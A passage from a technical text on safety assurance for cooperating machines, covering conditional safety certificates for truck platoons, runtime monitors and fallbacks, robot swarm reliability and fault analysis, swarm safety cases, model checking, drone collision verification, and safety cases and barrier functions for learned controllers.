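Schneider and Trapp turned the idea into a specific kind of document, the conditional safety certificate or ConSert. Safety experts or an authorised body check and issue it during development. It lists the guarantees a machine can offer, ranked from best to worst, and the conditions for each. There are two kinds of condition:

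- a demand is something another member must guarantee, such as that its reported speed is accurate to within 2 km/h;
- runtime evidence is a yes-or-no fact established during operation, such as that radio messages take less than 300 milliseconds.

Each guarantee $g$ is a Boolean function of the demands $d$ and the runtime evidence $r$,

$$g=f(d_1,\dots,d_m,\;r_1,\dots,r_n),$$

which engineers build from AND and OR alone. Without NOT, a condition that becomes false can remove a guarantee but can never create one. If the software treats missing information as false, a lost message therefore always makes the group more cautious.

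*Overture*, a handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that develops ConSerts, describes two checks. The first takes place when machines meet or the group changes, and software checks whether their certificates fit together. The service one machine offers must be of the type the other requires, and the guaranteed range must fall within the required range. A guarantee of "at most 2 km/h" satisfies a demand for "at most 4 km/h", but not the reverse. The second takes place during operation, when each machine's monitor collects evidence, works out which of the machine's guarantees hold and sends them to the others. The calculation starts with machines that demand nothing and ends with the one responsible for the whole function.

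All the makers have to use the same definitions. If one maker measures speed error as an average and another as a maximum, their certificates may match when they shouldn't. ConSerts can handle new combinations of familiar machines, but not kinds of interaction that nobody defined beforehand.

### A certificate for two trucks

In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) write ConSerts for cooperative cruise control. A person drives the front truck, and the rear truck controls its own speed. The rear truck has final responsibility for safety because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio fails. The front truck reports its speed, which it can measure better than the rear truck can.

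The front truck guarantees a speed error of at most 2 km/h if its wheel-speed sensors are healthy and so is a separate estimate based on engine speed. If only the engine estimate is healthy, it guarantees 4 km/h. For the rear truck's best guarantee, the formula is

$$\text{high quality} = (\text{leader's error}\le 2\text{ km/h})\wedge(\text{delay}<300\text{ ms})\wedge(\text{own speed sensing healthy}).$$

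The medium guarantee accepts an error of 4 km/h. Reich and colleagues use the following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) but give no distances in metres. The distances below come from applying that formula at 80 km/h, with the front truck braking at up to 8 m/s² and the rear truck at 5 m/s². The rear truck responds after 0.3 seconds and doesn't accelerate in the meantime, while a driver responds after 1.5 seconds.

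| Delay under 300 ms | Rear truck's speed sensing healthy | Front truck's healthy sources | Guarantee | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wheels and engine | High quality | 27 m |
| Yes | Yes | Engine only | Medium quality | 28 m |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | No platooning | 52 m, driver in control |
| No | Yes | Any | No platooning | 52 m, driver in control |
| Yes | No | Any | No platooning | 52 m, driver in control |

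A failure of the wheel-speed sensors costs about a metre and a half. A certificate with only one level would have ended the platoon.

Evidence about the front truck's brakes would shorten the gap by far the most. If the rear truck knew that this particular front truck could not brake harder than 6 m/s², the best distance would fall from 27 to 17 metres. However, Reich and colleagues use worst-case assumptions for braking, and ENSEMBLE's partners found no reliable way to measure braking capability on the road. The certificate can therefore respond to changes in speed accuracy and radio delay, but not to how hard a particular truck can brake.

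Replacing an assumption with a measurement also creates work, because Reich and colleagues require any monitor that guards against a hazard to meet that hazard's integrity level. The hazard of following too closely has level D, so its monitor must also meet level D.

### Safety models that each machine carries

These ConSerts are part of a larger set of models called a Digital Dependability Identity, developed by the European project DEIS. It contains a machine's safety claims, the evidence for them and the machine's demands on other machines, all formally linked. Engineers produce it during design, assessors certify it when the machine is released, and it must be maintained for the rest of the machine's life. The truck carries a reduced version with only what it needs to monitor conditions and work out its guarantees.

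SESAME, a later European project on teams of robots, continued the work on executable versions. Fraunhofer IESE says the project's work to fully integrate ConSerts into the wider framework is unfinished.

Kabir and Papadopoulos, who also worked within DEIS, give each machine a software agent that runs such models. One part of the agent detects symptoms, another looks for their cause, and a reasoning engine exchanges conclusions with other agents and recommends what to do. Kabir and Papadopoulos criticise methods that rely on certificates or contracts written for foreseeable situations.

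The criticism only partly applies to ConSerts. They match guarantees to demands, so they don't need a list of possible system combinations, but engineers still have to foresee every kind of evidence and every fallback. The example with three factory robots doesn't prove that the agents can do better, because a computer could have checked every case in advance. Each robot has eight possible states of health, and there are six ways to divide drilling, inserting and tightening among them, which makes 3,072 cases.

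### Adjusting the gap during the journey

*Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication*, by Pop, Scholle and colleagues, describes SafeCOP's runtime manager, which is software on each machine that supervises cooperation. The manager first checks that the machines have compatible software and approved settings. It then monitors their contracts and disables the cooperative function if one fails. Its records go into a "living safety case". A group might start with a provisional certificate for laboratory use and earn a broader one as evidence accumulates.

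For truck platoons, Medawar and colleagues link the permitted gap to the number of late or missing messages. A message is late after 50 milliseconds and counts as missing after 100.

| Late or missing in one second | Mode | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 radio messages | Platoon | 5 m |
| 3 to 6 radio messages | Platoon | 10 m |
| More than 6 radio messages, but at most 3 readings of the truck's own motion | Adaptive cruise control | 20 m |
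| More than 3 readings of its own motion, while in adaptive cruise control | Cruise control | 30 m |

Counting failures per second ignores whether they are consecutive. If messages are due every 100 milliseconds and three in a row go missing, the radio warning that the truck ahead is braking reaches the follower 0.3 seconds late. At 80 km/h the follower covers 6.7 metres in that time, so it would use up the 5-metre gap even if both trucks had identical brakes. In the last row, ordinary cruise control holds a speed, not a distance, and the contract does not specify how the truck would keep 30 metres away from a vehicle that slows down. Medawar and colleagues call such contracts inherently incomplete and want to use the runtime manager's records to find where they fail.

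Müller (2019), in *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*, allows evidence to be numerical as well as yes or no, so the gap between vehicles can change smoothly. The vehicles negotiate the best mode of cooperation before they start. While they drive, the connections between the checks stay fixed, because rearranging them would make the response time unpredictable. They can negotiate again only after leaving the first mode in a safe state.

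The shortest gap in Müller's platoon depends on three pieces of evidence: the front truck has found no hazard and will pass on any warning at once, the follower has good traction, and the two trucks have reliably detected each other. If the front truck stops confirming the first, the follower drops back far enough to detect the front truck's braking by itself. If the follower loses traction or can't detect the front truck, it warns the driver and begins to stop. Agreement to drive in a platoon is a separate piece of evidence, so a truck can leave normally without setting off emergency braking.

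### Detecting, switching and permitting

A monitor only detects problems. If a truck gets too close to the one ahead, the monitor may record this or sound an alarm, but something else has to act. Even a correct alarm can be hard to interpret. Rushby suggests comparing software's behaviour in service with its behaviour in tests, but a difference may mean either a fault or a harmless situation that nobody tested.

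In the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complex controller normally drives the machine, and a much simpler, trusted controller takes over when a monitor finds that the machine is close to leaving the states from which the simpler controller can keep it safe. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this kind of protection for functions too complex to verify fully. The cruise-control rule that Loos and colleagues proved could serve as the switching condition in a truck. A learned controller could choose any permitted acceleration while the rule's inequality held, and otherwise a simple controller would brake. The safety proof would then cover the monitor and the braking controller, whatever the learned controller did.

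A ConSert changes what the machine may do. When the front truck's wheel sensors fail, the permitted distance rises from 27 to 28 metres, even if both trucks are driving perfectly. A monitor must supply the certificate's evidence, and a controller must carry out the resulting decision.

A permission can change in milliseconds, but vehicles take longer to change the gap between them, as the platoon with failing radio links showed. Trains take longer still. In the earlier example of virtually coupled trains 246 metres apart at 160 km/h, the follower would need more than a minute to drop back to its absolute braking distance, even if it slowed by 36 km/h. An assessor should therefore approve a short gap only if the fallback is safe when it starts from that gap, not just once the gap has widened.

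A fallback can also do harm when a false alarm triggers it. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. According to Rushby, the software had classified a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the system, but the reading was correct. In a platoon, a false alarm could make the last truck brake sharply in front of a following car.

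### False and outdated evidence

Suppose a front truck reports that it can't brake harder than 6 m/s², but its real limit is 8 m/s². A follower that brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay keeps 10.4 metres away at 80 km/h, as the formula requires. If the front truck makes an emergency stop, the follower hits it at a relative speed of about 29 km/h, even though every condition in the certificate was true as far as the follower could tell.

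Secure radio doesn't prevent this. Pop and colleagues want a layer of software that protects messages from corruption and tampering, but a message can arrive intact and still be false. The follower can compare a reported speed with its own radar and catch large errors, but it has nothing to compare with a reported braking limit. A recent brake test by an independent workshop would be better evidence than the truck's own report, although load and brake temperature change between tests.

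Evidence can also be true when the monitor checks it and false a moment later. If the radio fails just as the front truck starts to brake, the follower gets no warning until the next message is 0.3 seconds overdue. Fraunhofer IESE's monitor then takes a majority vote over recent samples, so one bad reading doesn't change the result. With three samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, the vote can take another 0.2 seconds to change. Even if the follower brakes as soon as it loses its guarantee, it responds after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3 and needs 31 metres instead of 27. The response time in the distance formula must therefore include the permitted age of the evidence and the voting time.

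Longer allowances don't help when road conditions change. A follower may have good traction now and reach ice a second later. But the front truck reaches the ice first, and in Müller's design, when that truck has traction problems, it stops confirming that platooning is safe.

### Two views of one platoon

Members may also have conflicting information about the group. Müller's trucks each measure the distance between them with their own sensors, and the follower compares the two measurements. If they differ too much, the follower no longer has the evidence it needs for a short gap.

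The two trucks' measured distances can match even when a car is between them. If a 5-metre car cuts into the middle of a 21-metre gap, both trucks measure 8 metres to the car. Müller also requires each truck to confirm that it has reliably detected the other, so the check is limited by how well the trucks can recognise each other.

Similarly, after the middle truck leaves a group of three, the rear truck may still be using the departed truck's braking limit. Each guarantee should therefore name the vehicle it concerns, and should lapse as soon as a different vehicle is ahead.

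While two trucks disagree about the gap between them, the follower can use the longer of the two values. But two warehouse robots that both give way at a junction may wait forever, so they need a rule that decides which goes first without relying on their views of each other.

### A monitor that shares its sensor

Suppose a truck's radar locks on to a car 40 metres ahead in the next lane, when the truck directly ahead is only 10 metres away. The controller accelerates. A monitor that uses the same radar also measures a gap of 40 metres and raises no alarm. Running the monitor on a separate computer would protect it from the controller's software faults but not from the radar's error.

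Something similar happened on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements. Rushby points out that it would not have been feasible to monitor the assumption directly, since a system can't always detect which of its parts are faulty. He suggests that the autopilot could have switched to a different source of data.

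Reich and colleagues use two different sources for the front truck's speed, its wheels and its engine. These are not fully independent either, because if the driven wheels spin on ice, both their readings and the engine estimate will be too high. The undriven wheels still give a more accurate figure, provided the software can identify which readings are reliable.

### Trials and acceptance

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from worked designs and simulations. Reich and colleagues developed their certificates for an industrial case study but report no driving tests. Kabir and Papadopoulos tried their reasoning model on hypothetical robot failures. The SafeCOP partners planned demonstrators, including boats surveying a port and robots moving hospital beds. Medawar and colleagues published only initial results for the platoon.

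Müller went further and simulated a platoon of Gator utility vehicles in detailed 3D. The real vehicles already had the sensors, but for legal reasons they were not ready for practical use. He also compared ways of evaluating the contracts quickly, and left tests on real vehicle computers for later. Fraunhofer IESE ran its monitors on hardware, a small 64 MHz circuit board. That test measured how long the logic takes to calculate, not whether the evidence is true or a vehicle stops in time.

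No regulator appears to have let a platoon, a train formation or a robot fleet operate based on such a certificate. The developers of ConSerts report that independent certification bodies took part in some industrial applications, but they name no approved product. Pop and colleagues expect that certification standards may have to change. One reason, according to Reich and colleagues, is that established standards such as ISO 26262 assume that all the evidence exists before release.

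A ConSert may be easier to accept than the phrase "runtime certification" suggests, because the machines make no judgements of their own. The rear truck's certificate has four yes-or-no conditions, two about the front truck's speed and two about the rear truck's own evidence. An assessor can examine all 16 combinations before the truck is sold. The front truck is harder to assess because it may come from another maker and have monitors that this assessor has never seen.

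## Robot swarms: reliability and safety requirements for the whole

A conditional certificate suits a few vehicles that know which one is ahead. In a swarm, dozens or hundreds of robots react to whatever is nearby, and none has a fixed partner. Proponents of swarms often give a simpler reason to trust them: losing a few of so many robots hardly matters, which is partly right about getting work done but much weaker as an argument about safety.

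### How far spare robots help

Suppose a swarm has $n$ robots, each works throughout a job with probability $r$, and the job needs at least $k$ of them. If the robots fail independently, the probability that enough of them work is

$$R=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{n-i}.$$

A swarm that can do its job when at least k of its n robots work is called a k-out-of-n system. Suppose a job needs eight of ten robots, and each robot works with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all ten work is 0.599, that exactly nine work is 0.315, and that exactly eight work is 0.075, for a total of about 0.99. The swarm is therefore more reliable than any single robot in it. If the job needs all ten robots, the swarm's reliability falls to 0.60.

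The formula assumes that a failed robot only stops contributing. Suppose each robot also has a 1% chance of failing in a way that hinders the others, and that one such robot is enough to stop the job. The chance that no robot fails this way is $0.99^{10}=0.90$ with ten robots and $0.99^{100}=0.37$ with 100. The swarm of 100 therefore finishes at most 37% of its jobs, however many of its robots are spares.

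Common-cause failures also limit a swarm's reliability, as the Orlando drone show suggests. If a shared fault stops the whole swarm on one job in 50, adding spares cannot raise its reliability above 0.98.

Even a correct value of $R$ gives only the probability that the swarm completes its work, and does not measure safety. A swarm that stops working may be harmless, or it may be blocking a fire exit. Adding robots also increases the number of pairs that could collide, from 45 with ten robots to 4,950 with 100.

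### Robots that anchor the others

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) studies a swarm that surrounds a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Each robot broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours, and turns back when it loses too many radio links. These rules produce a ring around the beacon, although no robot is instructed to form one.

They used failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each possible fault and works forwards to its consequences. They considered six faults, each affecting one robot or a small share of the swarm.

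| Fault | Effect on the swarm | Their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Motors fail | The robot stays in radio contact and anchors the others | Serious when the swarm has to move |
| Radio fails | The robot wanders off | Minor |
| Obstacle sensors fail | The robot may hit obstacles or the beacon | Minor |
| Beacon sensor fails | Hardly any | None |
| Control software fails | The robot wanders off or, at worst, anchors the others | Minor to serious |
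| Everything fails | The robot becomes an obstacle to steer around | None |

One study of a robot swarm examined how each of six faults affected five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and moving towards a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but kept the others near it. A robot that had failed completely caused the least trouble.

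These ratings measure harm to the swarm's task. A fault that makes a robot lose its radio and wander off is rated minor, but beside a road or in a crowd it could be the most dangerous fault in the table. A safety case could reuse the list of faults and effects, but engineers would have to rate them again by harm to people. The analysis also covers only random faults in individual robots, not design errors, which identical robots share.

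Winfield and Nembrini then wrote a formula for the swarm's reliability. If $p_1$ is the chance that a robot's motors fail and $p_6$ the chance that it fails completely,

$$R=(1-p_1)^N-p_6^N.$$

This is the probability that no robot anchors the swarm and at least one still works. With $p_1=0.001$ and $p_6=0.1$, reliability is highest with three robots. They rightly warn against taking that optimum literally, because three robots could not surround anything. But for large swarms only the first term matters, and it falls with every robot added.

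### Disabling robots on purpose

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the anchoring effect on ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. The robots moved as a flock towards an infrared beacon. Each could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference pushed the flock towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This movement requires at least five robots.

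The researchers disabled one or two robots, either completely or by stopping only their motors, and measured how long the rest of the flock took to leave the failed robots behind. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| A failed robot with no effect on the others (for comparison) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely dead | 453 s |
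| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s |

With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. The stationary robots were still signalling, so their neighbours kept turning back towards them, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

Bjerknes and Winfield used these results to estimate the reliability of larger swarms. A larger flock moves more slowly and has further to go before it is clear of a failed robot, so the time to get clear is proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. They assumed that a swarm can cope with the failure of up to 10% of its robots, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. A swarm of 40 then needs 59 minutes to get clear, during which 4.6 robots fail on average, more than the four it can lose. Its estimated reliability is about 0.5, compared with 0.9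 for a swarm of 20. If each robot ran for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 could reach 0.9.

That figure is a rough extrapolation, because nobody tested 40 robots. The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, the eight hours come from records of 13 other machines, and the model treats every failure as a motor failure. But refuting the general claim that swarms become more reliable as they grow takes only one counterexample, and the experiments provide good evidence of one.

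Both papers suggest that healthy robots should detect and isolate faulty ones, much as an immune system does. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) goes further and argues for dealing with gradual wear before it becomes a failure. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) deals with faults that come and go. Such methods could prevent much of the anchoring, although false alarms would take healthy robots out of service.

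### AERoS and the cloakroom

Safety requirements for individual robots do not limit how often the robots jam a doorway together. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* offers designers ten questions and points out that systematic assessment of swarm safety has received little attention. The most detailed proposal, *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), adapts AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine-learning components, into a six-stage process for assuring emergent behaviour. Its example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

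1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the robots, the building and the expected behaviour, and trace how one robot's fault can affect its neighbours and become a hazard of the whole swarm. For example, a robot with a broken wheel motor might stop in a passage, others might queue behind it, and the queue might block the way out. Real chains of events are seldom this simple, as Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge.
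2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn the swarm's hazards into measurable limits, for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst acceptable case.
3. **Data.** They decide what each robot may know and how to test the swarm. In the cloakroom, robots exchange data only within 5 metres, and the simulations must cover every type of fault evenly.
4. **Behaviour.** They write rules for the individual robot and test whether the swarm does its job. A lower top speed, for instance, is one way to reduce hard collisions.
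5. **Verification.** They choose a method to suit each requirement. Physical or simulated tests suit faulty wheels, whose motion is hard to model, and a probabilistic model suits the time robots spend standing still.
6. **Deployment.** They put the software on the real robots, record where reality differs from the tests, and run trials in a controlled area where they can shut down the whole swarm.

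At each stage engineers also fill in an argument pattern, a template that links claims to their context and evidence. The first template connects the swarm's safety requirements to the descriptions of the robots, their surroundings and their expected behaviour. The six completed templates together form the safety case.

The requirements are of four kinds.

| Kind | Limit in normal conditions | Limit with faults |
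|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s per day | Such collisions rise by less than 0.1% when 10% of robots lose all communication |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery area | The number of stationary robots rises by less than 10% when half the wheel motors fail in 50% of robots |
| Human safety | Robots stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest | Encounters with people rise by less than 10% when 10% of robots lose all communication |
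| Environment | The swarm works on dry, smooth floors with slopes of up to 20 degrees | – |

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulated copy of their 4-metre-square laboratory. They did not check the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. The speed limits near guests may depend on such devices.

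AERoS requires engineers to state in advance how much worse a swarm may perform when a given share of its robots fail. An argument based only on the number of robots does not require this. The figures are harder to defend, because Abeywickrama and colleagues chose them by considering the hazards, the available measurements and what the robots could realistically achieve, rather than deriving them from a tolerable rate of injury.

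Some of the limits would also be difficult to test. If "fewer than one collision per day" is an average, a swarm could have 300 hard collisions a year and still comply. If it applies to each day, it forbids such collisions, and the requirement does not specify how many collision-free days would be enough evidence. If the normal rate is below one a day, a rise of 0.1% means fewer than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical trial could detect.

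The simulated room was too small to test whether robots slow down in time as guests approach across a large hall. Robots must stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest, and a guest standing in the middle of a 4-metre-square room is within 3 metres of every point in it, so every robot would have to stay below that speed everywhere. Abeywickrama and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet worked through the whole process for any swarm, so the cloakroom example illustrates how to write such a safety case but is not a complete one.

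### Five robots and a fire exit

A follow-up study by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the example. Five robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square to find and deliver three carriers. They had to stay out of a red zone, 85 by 185 centimetres, in front of a fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

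The swarm broke the rule at every level. At least one robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds in the detailed simulations and 73 seconds in the real trials. This is unsurprising because the robots had no way to recognise the zone. If five robots had been spread evenly at random, at least one would have been in it for about 91 seconds.

The study shows how far simulation can differ from reality. More than one robot was in the buffer around the red zone for 11 seconds in the detailed simulations and 44 seconds in the real trials. The cameras in the real trials also lost track of robots under carriers, so 10 to 21% of the position data was missing.

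The researchers also fed the simulation data into the probabilistic model checker PRISM. In the model they built from the detailed simulations, a robot was in the red zone in 46 of 200 one-second steps, the same as the simulations' average. This agreement adds almost no confidence, because the model's result came from the simulation data. The real trials were much better evidence, even though there were only five.

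### Probabilistic model checking

A model written independently of the simulations can contribute more. PRISM calculates the probability of an event over all possible histories of a model, including rare ones that a simulation might never produce. This is difficult for a swarm because the number of states is so large. If each of 100 robots is doing one of five things, there are about $8\times10^{69}$ combinations.

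In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher reduced the number of combinations to about 4.6 million by counting how many robots were searching instead of tracking which ones. This works when all the robots are identical. The paper models 100 to 500 robots that search for food, carry it home and rest. One result was a probability of 0.99 that, after the first 2,000 seconds, the number of searching robots never falls below ten.

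This method is better suited to questions about the average state of a swarm than to questions about hazards. It calculates the expected number of robots moving from one activity to another and rounds it to a whole number. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in front of a fire exit at a given moment. The expected number there is 0.1, which rounds to zero, but if the robots move independently, the chance that at least one is there is about 10%. The model also leaves out collision avoidance, so it provides no evidence about collisions.

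Konur and colleagues report a probability of 0.59 that a swarm's energy stays at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds. The calculation covers every swarm size from 100 to 500 robots and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, so the figure seems to be the share of these settings in which the swarm succeeds, not the chance of success for any particular swarm.

Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, add faults to the model and allow any number of robots. A fault changes one of a robot's variables, for example by reversing a yes-or-no value, and the engineer sets the probability that this happens. The engineer can then ask whether the swarm recovers from a fault with a probability above 0.9. As with the cutoff proofs for trains in a tunnel, no method works for every such question. The model allows at most one fault at each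 step, so it cannot represent a software error that affects many robots at the same time.

*Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents a related method for calculating the largest share of faulty members with which a group still meets its requirement. This method could replace one of the guesses in the beacon study, where Bjerknes and Winfield had to estimate that share as 10% from a few runs.

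### Simulating faults

Simulation can include physical details that would make a formal model unmanageable, such as a robot turning in circles on one working wheel. Engineers introduce a fault into some simulated robots and compare the swarm's performance with and without it.

*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) gives an illustrative example with 25 robots that deliver items. The swarm tolerated up to two robots that always reported being in the delivery area, and up to two that could not pick anything up. It tolerated three failures of a third type but none of a fourth. A claim that a swarm tolerates three failures therefore means little unless it specifies the type of fault.

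Engineers can repeat such tests thousands of times at little cost, but the tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to include. The simulator may also predict better results than the real robots achieve, as it did for the fire exit.

### Limits that each robot enforces

Engineers can instead give each robot a limit that it obeys regardless of what the rest of the swarm does. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, did this with eight drones outdoors. Twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its satellite positioning, and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone found that its box overlapped another drone's, it braked and hovered.

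To test this, the researchers repeatedly ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 impending collisions an average of 3.2 seconds ahead and avoided them. Such tests are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and found that 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% used more than three drones.

The result is encouraging but not enough to show that the accident rate is very low. The average warning of 3.2 seconds does not show how short the shortest warning was. The 140 cases may not be independent, because the paper also counts 140 flights by individual drones, and drones that flew together shared the same test.

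The radio was the weakest part, delivering only about 60% of messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages arrives with probability $1-0.4^5=0.99$. That assumes independent losses, which is as doubtful here as it was for the trains' radio. The calculation also counts a warning as a success if it arrives just as the drones collide, too late to brake. The longest radio delay they recorded was 2.8 seconds. The fifth message is sent two seconds after the first, so with that delay it would arrive 4.8 seconds after the first was sent, and the boxes look only four seconds ahead.

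A mathematical proof can cover swarms of any size. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones never come closer to each other than a set distance, even if some fail and others join at any time. The proof proceeds one time step at a time, like the one for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Drones that can sense each other choose positions that keep them apart, and drones outside each other's sensor range are too far apart to meet within one step.

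The theorem applies only if every drone starts, or joins, at a safe distance from all the others and can find a permitted position within reach at every step. If a drone has no such position, perhaps because others surround it, the guarantee no longer holds and only tests can show what happens.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) uses enforced limits to handle faults inside each drone. It treats the swarm's coordination software as untrusted and adds a monitor on separate hardware, as in the Simplex architecture. The monitor slows a drone if a motor is faulty, lands it if satellite positioning is poor, and returns it to base if the radio link is lost. The other drones are notified of the fault and take over the work.

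Giacomossi and colleagues aim for less than one uncontrolled crash of a single drone in 10 million hours. To meet this target, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of dangerous faults. If a drone develops such a fault once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 0.09% of them, the drone crashes about once in 11 million hours. With 100 drones in the air, there would be about one crash in 110,000 hours. These figures come from a reliability model, and the team has not yet flown the system. A response that is sensible for one drone could also fail because of interactions between drones. For example, if jamming cut every radio link at once, all the drones would head for the same base together.

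### Choosing a method for each requirement

Enforced limits would give the strongest evidence that the fire exit in the cloakroom will stay clear. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to avoid it. Keeping the exit clear would then depend mainly on whether each robot detects the beacon and stops in time, and much less on how the swarm moves. Engineers can test detection and stopping one robot at a time. For example, a robot travelling at its top speed of 2 m/s has to brake at at least 4 m/s² to stop within the 50-centimetre buffer.

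The limit on stationary robots is different because no single robot can ensure that it is met. In a swarm of five, one robot stopped outside the delivery area is 20% of the swarm, twice what the requirement allows. Enforced limits make this requirement harder to meet because they work by stopping robots. Engineers therefore need models and simulated faults to estimate how often robots that stop for safety would jam the cloakroom, and trials with real robots to check the estimate.

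## Members that learn or plan with language models

Kamali and colleagues could check how a platoon vehicle makes decisions because people had written each of its plans. Other machines learn their behaviour through training, which makes it harder to support the third premise of the safety case, that each member performs its duties.

### What training takes away

A trained controller is usually a neural network, a long list of numbers that a computer adjusts until the network's outputs are good on a set of examples. One drone controller described below is 1.5 megabytes, and no part of it corresponds to a rule like "never change lane before the leader agrees", so a reviewer cannot find a bad rule by reading it. Tools can prove some properties of neural networks, but in the worst case the known methods take exponentially longer as the network grows.

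Good results on the examples are also weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. If a truck's training data contained no motorcycles cutting in, the truck may brake for one correctly, late or not at all.

Updates are also difficult because retraining a network to fix one mistake may alter its decisions anywhere, whereas when an engineer edits a written plan, colleagues can re-check the properties that depend on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, warns against assuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change.

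### Safety cases for learned members

Three guides help engineers argue that a learned machine is safe, but each is about a single machine or a part of one.

| Guide | Subject | What it covers | Treatment of other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One learned component | Scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | Only through requirements that the system's engineers pass down |
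| SACE | One autonomous system | Eight stages, from the operating context to verification | Part of the surroundings; collaboration is left out |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI inside one road vehicle | Requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring after release | Part of the surroundings |

The University of York developed AMLAS, which AERoS adapts for swarms. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) applied the AMLAS stages for scope, requirements and deployment to a model car that meets three other cars at a four-way junction. The resulting safety case omits the stages on data, training and verification, which would have to supply most of the evidence that the learned component meets its requirements.

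SACE, also from York, covers the whole machine and leaves its learned components to AMLAS. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) divide the top claim into one that the machine is safe within its defined operating context and another that it remains safe when it leaves that context. They assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe" and state that the guidance does not explicitly cover multiple systems working together.

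This gap matters because each member's operating context includes the other members. If one maker retrains its robots, another maker's robots may leave their approved context even though they haven't been changed. SACE requires evidence that a machine recognises when it has left its context. A robot can detect a wet floor, but it would have trouble detecting that neighbouring robots now give way slightly later.

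ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. A truck maker could use it to argue that a learned camera system detects the truck ahead. An analysis of the platoon would still have to establish what each truck must do for the others.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid relying entirely on a learned controller by limiting what it may do. A control barrier function $h$ gives every state $x$ of the machines a number, chosen so that no state with $h(x)\ge 0$ is a collision. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, use the standard definition. In every state, the machines must be able to carry out at least one command $u$ for which

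$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(x)).$$

$\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero, so $h$ can fall quickly while it is large but cannot fall once it reaches zero. Machines that start with $h\ge 0$ and always choose a command that satisfies the inequality never collide.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along an aisle, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let $d$ be the distance between their centres in metres, with $h=d-1$ and $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. The robots may then approach each other at up to $0.5(d-1)$ metres per second, which is 2 m/s when they are 5 metres apart, 1 m/s at 3 metres and 0 m/s at 1 metre.

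The robots can share this limit equally without exchanging commands. At 3 metres, each may advance at 0.5 m/s. If the second robot ignores the rule and drives at 1.5 m/s, they approach each other at 2 m/s, twice the limit, even though the first robot has stayed within its share.

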